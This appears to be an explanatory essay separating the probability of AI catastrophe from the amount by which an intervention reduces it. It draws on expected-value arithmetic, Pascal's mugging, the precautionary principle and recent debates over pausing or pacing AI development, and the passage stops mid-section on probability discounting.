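# Confusing the Probability of AI Catastrophe with the Probability That an Intervention Averts It

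## Two probabilities: that catastrophe comes, and that an action prevents it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), catastrophe usually means an outcome on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers, company heads and commentators often put a number on its probability, informally called "p(doom)". Someone deciding whether to pass a law, postpone a product or fund a research programme also needs to know how much that step would lower the probability. Because both numbers concern the probability of the same disaster, people on opposite sides of the argument about AI mistake one for the other.

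Knowing how often people catch colds isn't enough to tell whether a daily vitamin C tablet is worth buying, because that also depends on what the tablet does. Nearly everyone catches a cold sooner or later, but the review *Vitamin C and Infections* reports that regular doses have not lowered the average number of colds in the general population. In the six largest trials that used at least a gram a day, the risk of a cold was 0.99 times the risk in the placebo group, which is no detectable difference. The tablets do have some benefits. *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* reports that they shorten an adult's cold by about 8% and prevent some colds among people under heavy physical stress, such as athletes and soldiers.

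### Baseline risk, efficacy and risk reduction

An intervention is any action that someone takes to lower a risk, whether a treaty, a delay, a donation or a choice of career. The baseline risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe if nobody carries out the intervention in question. The risk reduction, Δ (the Greek letter delta), is the baseline risk minus the risk that remains with the intervention. The efficacy, e, is the share of the baseline risk that the intervention removes, which is Δ divided by p. It follows at once that

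Δ = p × e.

In *What is the point*, a paper on breast cancer screening, Keen and Keen (2009) explain the arithmetic with side airbags. Suppose that an average driver has a 1% chance of a non-fatal injury in a year (p), and that side airbags remove 30% of that risk (e). Airbags then reduce the number of drivers injured from 10 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, so Δ is 0.3 percentage points. About 333 cars need side airbags to prevent one injury a year.

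Doctors call Δ the absolute risk reduction and e the relative risk reduction. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* warns that people often misunderstand these terms and wrongly compare one directly with the other. The airbag's relative risk reduction of 30 per cent sounds much better than its absolute risk reduction of three in a thousand, though both describe the same effect.

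The same distinction applies to the claim that mammography saves lives, which Keen and Keen examined. They estimate that a 50-year-old woman who isn't screened has a 0.88% chance of dying of breast cancer in the next 15 years. If repeated screening reduces that risk by 20%, their central assumption, it saves about 1.8 women in every 1,000. Even a programme that prevented every breast cancer death would save only about nine in 1,000, the number who would otherwise have died.

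No intervention can remove more than the whole of a risk, so e cannot exceed 100% and Δ cannot exceed p. The baseline risk therefore limits how much any action can reduce the probability of catastrophe. A larger baseline risk raises that limit, but does not by itself mean that an intervention will work.

Looking at p is still useful when efficacy stays the same. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that removes 25% of every patient's risk. Doctors must treat 100 typical patients, whose baseline risk is 4%, to spare one of them, but only 20 high-risk patients, whose baseline risk is 20%. A risk five times as high means a reduction five times as large, so a person who looks only at p will rank the patients correctly. But the example assumes that efficacy is constant. Between two different dangers, or two ways of tackling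 one danger, e can differ, and it can vary far more widely than p does.

If a danger has a baseline risk of 1% and an intervention removes half of that risk, the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, or 1 in 200. If another danger has a baseline risk of 50% and an intervention removes 0.001% of that risk, the reduction is 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 200,000. The first intervention reduces risk by a thousand times as much as the second, even though the danger it addresses is fifty times less likely.

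Some writers on AI risk already measure Δ. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and examines how many microdooms one more career in AI safety would avert. The two interventions above would avert 5,000 and 5 microdooms, respectively. Other writers rank dangers by baseline risk. For example, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* treats a 1% chance of catastrophe as enough to make AI the most important existential risk. This kind of ranking doesn't establish where effort would do the most good.

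An intervention can also cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* and a commenter in the forum discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* both raise this possibility about AI safety work itself. Δ is therefore the probability that the intervention averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, minus the probability that it causes one.

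### Expected value and the threshold probability

How large a reduction must be to be worth buying depends on its price and on what is at stake. The standard way to combine these is expected value, which Hájek and Jackson introduce in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a coin bet. Heads wins $10, tails loses $1, and declining the bet changes nothing. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Betting therefore has an expected value of $4.50, which is half of $10 minus half of $1. Declining has an expected value of zero, so betting is the better choice by this standard.

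The $4.50 is the average over a long run of tosses, though no single toss pays that amount. The theory applies the same calculation to a choice made only once. When the results are not money, or when a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, philosophers replace dollars with utility, a measure of how much the person values each result, and calculate expected utility.

For a catastrophe the sum is just as short. Let L be the loss if it happens and C the cost of the intervention. Without the intervention, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to (p − Δ) × L, and somebody has to pay C. The intervention is worth carrying out if what it saves exceeds what it costs:

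p × e × L > C.

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the condition on the baseline risk alone:

p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest baseline risk at which an intervention of that cost and efficacy pays for itself.

Engineers and regulators have used this formula for decades. By 2009, American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than in 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied the formula to that increase in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, multiplying the probability of a successful attack by the losses it would cause and by the reduction in risk. In a Slate article, they illustrate the procedure with an everyday case, a dangerous bend in a road. An analyst estimates how often cars crash there, what a crash costs, and how much a warning sign or crash barrier would lower either figure.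 The analyst then multiplies these estimates and compares the result with the price of the sign or barrier.

For homeland security, Mueller and Stewart assumed, generously in their view, that the new spending removed 45% of the risk. If a typical attack does $100 million of damage, the threshold is $75 billion divided by $45 million, or 1,667. No probability can be that high, so they read the result as a frequency: the spending pays only if it stops 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded. For a nuclear explosion in Manhattan with losses of $5 trillion, one attack every 30 years would be enough. The 45% is an assumption, but it makes little difference to the conclusion about ordinary attacks, since even spending that removed the entire risk would have to stop 750 of them a year. Mueller and Stewart also complain that the Department of Homeland Security seemed to identify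 a possible harm and then act on it without checking whether the measure reduced the risk enough to justify its cost.

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only once and would cause a loss of $10 trillion, and an intervention costs $10 billion. The cost is 0.1% of the loss, and dividing 0.1% by the efficacy gives the threshold.

| Efficacy (e) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
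| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

If the intervention has less than a 0.1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, its expected savings are less than its $10 billion cost, even if the catastrophe would otherwise be certain.

The table also shows roughly when a disagreement about p matters to the decision. Suppose one person puts the baseline risk at 5% and another at 50%. If the intervention removes 10% of the risk, both should support it, and if it removes 0.05%, both should reject it. Their disagreement matters only at efficacies in between, such as 1%, where the threshold is a baseline risk of 10%.

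Experts also leave out efficacy. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a *Reason* magazine report on a talk by the American judge Richard Posner, describes how he assessed spending against a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. Posner put the loss at $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars) and federal research spending at $2 billion a year. He divided the spending by the loss to get an "implied" annual probability of 1 in 500,000. He thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little.

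Posner's division is equivalent to the threshold formula with e set at 100%, which assumes that $2 billion of research would eliminate the danger. If the research removes only 1% of the danger, the threshold rises to 1 in 5,000. The existing budget may well meet that threshold too. At an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, it pays for itself as long as it removes more than 0.2% of the danger. Whether the next billion dollars would do as much is a separate question, and answering it requires some knowledge of biodefence research.

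A larger loss, by contrast, lowers the thresholds. Ten trillion dollars is a small figure for human extinction, given that Posner's estimate for 100 million deaths is $1 quadrillion. With a loss that large, every threshold in the table falls by a factor of 100, so an intervention with an efficacy of 1% needs a baseline risk of only 0.1%. The formula sets no upper limit on the loss, so for any efficacy and baseline risk above zero, some loss is large enough to justify the cost.

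### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, used the extreme case to argue for religion. His wager, as Hájek and Jackson set it out, is a choice between wagering for God (by believing, or by living as a believer) and not doing so. If God exists, the believer gains salvation, which has infinite value. Every other outcome has finite value, including living a pious life if there is no God. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility for anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, however small.

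Philosophers have found many faults with this argument, several of which come from its use of infinite utility. Hájek, for example, points out that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is infinity. So does entering a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the wager. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer wagering outright.

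The mugging gets a similar result without infinity. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow.

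The threat is absurd, and anyone would give it a minute probability. Yudkowsky argues that this probability does not shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of victims. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis is less likely the longer its shortest description is. Since 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, the number of victims can grow enormously while the description hardly lengthens. Multiplying the tiny probability by the number of deaths still gives a gigantic expected loss compared with losing five dollars. Yudkowsky would not pay, and would sooner question his own grasp of rationality. He worried about an AI that calculated this way and lacked that instinct.

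Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue in which the victim is Pascal and the mugger, who has forgotten his gun, offers a reward instead. Pascal grants a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger is honest. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal answers that so large a payment is much less likely than a small one, because the man probably does not have the money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits until Pascal has committed to that number before setting the reward at 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

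Just before he does so, Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite. A person can escape Pascal's wager by refusing to allow infinities into the calculation, but this doesn't help against the mugger, who needs only a large enough finite number.

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, notes that the thought experiment requires very small probabilities as well as high stakes, though people sometimes apply the name to any case with a great deal at stake. The entry does not specify which probability has to be small, and in the original stories it hardly matters. Bostrom's Pascal faces no catastrophe, and the 1 in 10 quadrillion is the chance that giving up his wallet brings the reward. In Yudkowsky's version, the massacre is extremely improbable, and paying the mugger can't reduce its probability by more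 than that tiny amount, so p and Δ are both very small. Neither story includes a disaster that is likely to happen and very hard to prevent, but many of the people who argue over whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging see the danger from AI that way.

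## The case that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies action

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helped create deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He said of extinction, and of lesser disasters such as the destruction of democracies, that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, October 2025).

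Bengio used the same figure in April 2026, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This time he concluded from it that people should try several safety methods, including some with no guarantee of success, since nobody knows which will work. He was speaking partly of his own project, "Scientist AI", a system that learns to estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is developing it.

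One per cent is a baseline risk, which isn't enough by itself to show whether Scientist AI is worth paying for. But Bengio also told Wiblin that his mathematical work offered fairly strong assurances that the method could succeed, and that he saw no better path. He thought it foolish to rely entirely on patching existing systems with monitors that nobody trusts. His case for the project depends on these claims about efficacy at least as much as on the 1%.

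People who repeat the 1% without those reasons may mean that the danger deserves attention, that inexpensive precautions are worthwhile, or that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on others. Which of these they mean determines how much they need to know about how well an intervention would work.

### A low bar for attention

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that even unlikely catastrophes can deserve attention, because the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a phrase meant to be as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation". Price was replying to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. He takes no position on how large the risk is, but argues that the editors could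 not have had the expertise to dismiss it so confidently.

The principle rests on the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Emergency room doctors treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing one real heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas and concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction from AI must meet a much higher standard of proof than someone who wants to keep discussing it.

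Price's main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather caused the explosion by impairing the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied them, had warned his managers of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that flying in freezing weather was too dangerous. Thiokol at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Price also mentions the *Titanic*, which did not slow down despite warnings of icebergs.

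In both cases somebody could still have acted on the warning. If an engineer had noticed the fault only after the boosters were lit, the probability of disaster would have been far higher than on the day before, but nobody could have saved the crew, because the shuttle had no escape system.

An inquiry into a danger is therefore valuable if it can change what somebody does. Suppose an inquiry has a 1% chance of discovering a measure that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. With a baseline risk of 1% and a loss of $1 quadrillion, which was Posner's figure for 100 million deaths, the measure would save an expected $1 trillion, or $990 billion after its cost. A 1% chance of finding it is worth $9.9 billion, far more than most inquiries cost. An inquiry can also save money by showing that an expensive measure already in place does nothing. An inquiry that can neither find an effective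 measure nor identify a useless one does nothing about the catastrophe, however high the baseline risk.

So the case for attention makes a small assumption about efficacy, that the inquiry has some chance of finding something useful. This is reasonable to believe about a danger that people have only begun to study. Price's principle is a convincing reply to *Nature* because the editors wanted less discussion of the danger. It is much less helpful to a government that already takes the danger seriously and has to choose a law.

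### Cheap precautions

Some precautions cost so little compared with the possible loss that they are worth taking even if the risk is low and they would remove only a little of it. By the time of the Wiblin interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million. A 1% chance of losing $1 quadrillion is an expected loss of $10 trillion, so the $35 million is well spent if it removes more than about one part in 286,000 of the risk. Training a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading commercial models would cost billions of dollars. At $5 billion, the project would have to remove more than one part in 2,000 of the risk. That is still a small reduction for a method whose inventor believes it could stop AI systems from doing harm of their own accord.

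This is probably the best use of the 1% argument. It shows why research with an uncertain outcome can be worth funding, and Bengio was right that the lack of a guarantee is no objection. But the research needs some chance of working. If a 1% risk were enough by itself, it would equally justify giving the $35 million to a project with no chance of reducing that risk. An expected loss of $10 trillion would also appear to justify more than 285,000 projects of LawZero's size, each citing the same 1% risk, although together they couldn't remove more than that 1%.

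Some measures bring other benefits too, which makes their efficacy against catastrophe less important. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a proposal by Chisholm and Clarke for "dual purpose" policies, such as steps against climate change that also reduce local pollution. Price makes a related argument that good AI regulation has to deal with present and future harms together. If a testing requirement costs $100 million a year and prevents $80 million of ordinary fraud and accidents, the reduction in catastrophic risk has to justify only the remaining $20 million. If the ordinary benefits cover the whole cost, the requirement is worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is zero.

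### Imposing a risk on other people

Someone who calls a 1% risk unacceptable may mean that imposing it is wrong, whatever the costs and benefits. A drunk driver wrongs the other people on the road even if everyone gets home safely, and it is no defence that many other drivers were drunk too. On this view, a company has no right to expose eight billion people to a 1% chance of death without their agreement, and it has to stop whether or not stopping makes the world safer.

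The blogger Scott Alexander named a version of this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in order to argue against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which says that companies that take the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI, their employees must quit, and countries must ban or heavily restrict it, whether or not they expect others to carry on. Mowshowitz defends much of this. He thinks that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop. He isn't a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences), but he finds the deontological objection to building such a thing persuasive.

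Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attacks the plan that Alexander wants to keep available in case a general pause fails. Under this plan, the companies most concerned about safety would race ahead of the others, pause at the last moment to make their AI safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up. Buterin appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Every developer can believe it is on the good side and race for that reason. His objection would still apply even if the plan worked once.

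A rule against imposing risks needs some limit, since almost everything people do exposes somebody to a tiny danger. Price suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, and a 1% risk is 100,000 times as high.

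To cut the risk from 1% to 1 in 10 million, a measure would have to remove 99.999% of it. A measure that removed half would leave 0.5%, which is 50,000 times the limit. Yet if the catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 quadrillion, that measure would save $5 trillion in expectation and would be worth buying at almost any realistic price. So a risk can remain unacceptable even after an excellent intervention. The benchmark is useful for judging whether a developer may go ahead, but a government that can't get the risk down to 1 in 10 million still has to decide which of the available measures to adopt.

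The rule is also hard to extend from developers to the people who might restrain them. Neither a donor who funds safety research nor a legislator is imposing the risk. Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, discusses a similar attempt to defend environmental regulation on the grounds that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. He points out that when a government regulates, it is itself acting. Any harm from the regulation falls under its duty not to cause harm, while the case for regulating rests on its duty to protect people. A law that protects nobody does not fulfil that duty, so even a legislator who believes that building dangerous AI is simply wrong must ask whether a ban would prevent it.

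### What makes launches, ships and planes easy cases

It takes no calculation to see that *Challenger*'s managers should have waited. Waiting for warmer weather would have delayed the launch but removed nearly all the danger from cold seals, which Boisjoly had warned about. Other dangers would have remained, since according to Price the engineers estimated the chance of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches. Slowing the *Titanic* would also have given its crew a much better chance of avoiding the ice, though the ship would have reached New York late.

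Another common analogy is that no one would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Suppose a passenger values her life at $10 million and the trip at $500. The 1% risk then has an expected cost of $100,000. She can avoid all of it by giving up a $500 trip, so she shouldn't board. Now suppose she has to fly, and someone offers her a $500 seat that removes 0.1% of the danger. The seat is worth only $100 to her, so she should refuse it, even though the plane is just as likely to crash as in the first case.

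With AI, nearly everyone is like the passenger who has to fly, because refusing to use a chatbot doesn't make a person any safer from a catastrophe that kills everyone. A worldwide halt is the closest equivalent to staying at the gate, and it would remove most of the risk for as long as every country observed it. But a halt would be a much greater sacrifice than missing a trip, because it would delay the medical and economic benefits of more advanced AI.

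Delay also works differently for AI than it did for *Challenger*. Waiting would have made the launch safer because the weather in Florida was going to warm up anyway. Delaying an AI system makes it safer only if researchers use the time to learn how to control it or governments use the time to agree on rules.

The resemblance is weakest when one developer stops and the others may continue. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its rivals follow, and that a joint pause would halve the risk. If the attempt does no harm when it fails, its efficacy is 20% of 50%, or 10%. But stopping alone might give the lead to a more careless company and raise the risk by a tenth. An 80% chance of that subtracts 8 percentage points, leaving an efficacy of 2%. If stopping alone raised the risk by an eighth, the expected gain would be zero, and with any larger increase the intervention would make catastrophe more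 likely. These results are the same whether the baseline risk is 1% or 50%.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version that limits the possible damage. A leading company would announce that it had stopped making its models more capable, and move its staff to safety research and products. If the other companies didn't follow, it would start training again. In the example above, this reduces the loss from a failed attempt without giving up the chance that rivals join. Irving thinks it would be difficult to get companies to agree to such conditions, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

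Opponents in this argument choose analogies that already include very different answers about whether an intervention would work. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes several of Alexander's, including a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, and Ukraine surrendering unilaterally. In both cases, stopping alone leaves the danger in place or makes it worse. Pace prefers an analogy in which the government of Mexico learns that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow it and that a second militia plans to seize power first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that has just defeated the cartels should reward the second militia or arrest it as well. Here the government is strong enough to stop both groups. Readers will find Pace's analogy closer to the truth if they think governments can stop every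 AI developer, and Alexander's if they doubt that any government can.

### The remedy in the precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a much older version of this dispute. The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved that it will occur. According to Steel, Neil Manson (2002) and Per Sandin (1999) broke the principle into three conditions, concerning the harm, the state of knowledge about it and the proposed remedy. A person who says only that a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies action has named a harm and a state of knowledge but has not specified a remedy.

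The principle's official wordings differ on that third part. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". A measure that doesn't work can't be cost-effective, so the rule covers only measures that work. The 1998 Wingspread statement calls more broadly for "precautionary measures", but also requires people to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing. The philosopher David Resnik, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats. His criteria for a reasonable measure include being effective, cost-effective and in proportion to the threat.

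Stephen Gardiner starts from the cases in which precaution seems most clearly right. As Steel summarises them, nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe (an efficacy of 100%, in the terms used for AI) and costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. *Challenger* nearly fits this description. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that nobody disputes such cases, and that real environmental policy usually involves hard trade-offs.

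Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, shows how much the case for action changes when the remedy may fail. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it will harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, others that the lake will recover without it, and others that the lake will die either way. Hansson counts the lake's death as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5.

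Two well-known rules for cautious choice lead to opposite decisions here. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome with the iron is a dead lake and sick animals, a loss of 17, and the worst without it is a loss of 12, so maximin favours leaving the iron out. Under minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in the same circumstances. That maximum is 5 with the iron and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding the iron. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary rule, while Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret, partly because it can justify a precaution that may not work.

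When the outcome is uncertain, the iron is worth adding if there is more than a 5 in 12 chance, or about 42%, that the lake would die without it and survive with it. This is because the iron costs 5 in every case and saves 12 only in that one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the lake will die whatever anyone does and a 10% chance that iron will save it. The baseline risk is 90%, but the iron isn't worth adding. If instead there is a 50% chance that iron will save the lake and a 50% chance that it will recover unaided, the baseline risk is lower, at 50%, but the iron is worth adding.

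Precautions can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Steel explains that critics use this to pose a dilemma for defenders of the precautionary principle. The principle is trivial if it means only that people may act without complete certainty. If it requires action against every serious and plausible threat, it can forbid the precautions it recommends, because those carry serious risks too. Setting a minimum level of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction when the evidence that the precaution causes harm also meets that level.

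A 1% limit is open to the same objection. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe if it continues, and a 2% chance if it stops and a careless rival takes the lead. A rule against any choice with a 1% or greater chance of catastrophe forbids both. The company has to compare the two risks, which requires estimating the effect of stopping. Steel's own solution is proportionality, which a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides into two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it calls for. Efficiency means preferring the less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

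Dick Cheney, then vice-president of the United States, went further than any of these formulations after the attacks of September 2001. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Sunstein criticised the doctrine in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), arguing that an aggressive response to a small risk can create risks of its own. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the baseline risk by 100, so a response needs only a hundredth of the efficacy to be justified. But a response that does nothing to prevent an attack, such as raiding the wrong laboratory, is unjustified even if the attack is certain.

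### One danger and several remedies

Two measures against the same catastrophe share a baseline risk p and a loss L. Each saves an expected p × L × e / C per dollar, where e is its efficacy and C is its cost, so the better buy is the one with more efficacy per dollar. Raising the risk from 1% to 50% makes both fifty times as valuable and leaves their order unchanged. The baseline risk can still help decide whether a more effective measure is worth its higher price, but only after someone has estimated how much more effective it is.

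In late 2026, several people who agreed that advanced AI was very dangerous disagreed about this. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in what AI can do, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

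Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He considers stopping or pausing development neither feasible nor desirable, and opposes it because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that building it safely was impossible.

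Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share the worry but reach a different conclusion. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

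The group also estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay AI development. One measure is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help develop the next. Lifland expects that if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If the company kept to it throughout, this would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic is also delaying one large training run by six weeks. Using its model, the group estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

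These estimates are in days and months, so converting them into a reduction in risk requires judging how much safety people can gain in that time. If making AI safe took five extra years and every month helped equally, a delay of three and a half to five months would provide only 6% to 8% of the time needed. If a few careful months were enough to fix the main problems, the same delay could remove most of the risk. Lifland's group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and this explains more of its disagreement with Amodei than any difference over whether the danger justifies action.

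The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He recalls comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85. Slowing down would have helped the *Titanic* because the crew could have seen the ice in time to steer around it, but a driver who can't see the edge at any speed would still go over it, only a little later.

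In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example for its competitors, and says they often copy a safety practice when job applicants cite it as their reason for preferring Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right, the whole industry could adopt those standards and still be dangerous.

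Research and delay also compete for money. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated whether people who want to reduce AI risk should work on making AI systems pursue the right goals or on slowing their development. They exchanged and revised drafts in private, and their views moved much closer together. Bengio's 1% chance of catastrophe would have been an equally good reason for either approach.

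## The charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, and the reply that the risk is too high

Human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Some advocates have argued on these grounds that tiny reductions in the risk matter more than ending poverty. Critics call this a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which the same reasoning leads Pascal to hand his wallet to a mugger who promises him an enormous but very improbable reward.

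### The value of a millionth of a percentage point

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote Pascal's dialogue with the mugger, also made the best-known case for pursuing tiny reductions in extinction risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would therefore save at least 100 million lives in expectation.

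Bostrom also considers a future in which people spread through space and live as software, which he thinks could hold at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives, and then considers reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The correct product is 10^30, which is ten billion times larger, but the argument is the same with either figure. He writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

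The calculation uses only the size of the loss and the risk reduction, Δ. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the total existential risk this century typically put it at 10% to 20%. But the result would be the same if this baseline risk were 1% or 90%, provided that somebody could reduce it by the same amount.

A charity that relies on this argument needs hardly any evidence that its work achieves anything. The journalist Dylan Matthews met people who reasoned this way in the summer of 2015, at a conference for effective altruists at Google's offices in California. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews reports that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" beside the danger from AI. In a passage that Ball (2021) reprints in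 *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, he says people kept telling him that even a very small likelihood of reducing the risk from AI would do more good than fighting poverty, because 10^52 future people were at stake.

Matthews compared this to a wizard who says humanity is about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You may think there is almost no chance he is right, but by the attendees' reasoning you should still pay. Matthews called this a Pascal's mugging and thought it a serious problem for anyone who puts preventing extinction ahead of every other cause.

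In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), Ryan Carey objects that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit that Matthews used as his example, had rejected such arguments years earlier. Its founder, Yudkowsky, had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. But a reader who had been at the conference replied that people there had used the same reasoning on him, so Matthews had not invented the attendees who argued this way.

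### Too unlikely to happen, or too unlikely to be prevented

The philosopher Petra Kosonen separates two charges that are both called "mugging". In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), she asks what happens to longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally, if people treat very small probabilities as zero, a practice called probability discounting. Discounting gives Pascal a reason to keep his wallet, because he can ignore the minute chance that the mugger is honest.
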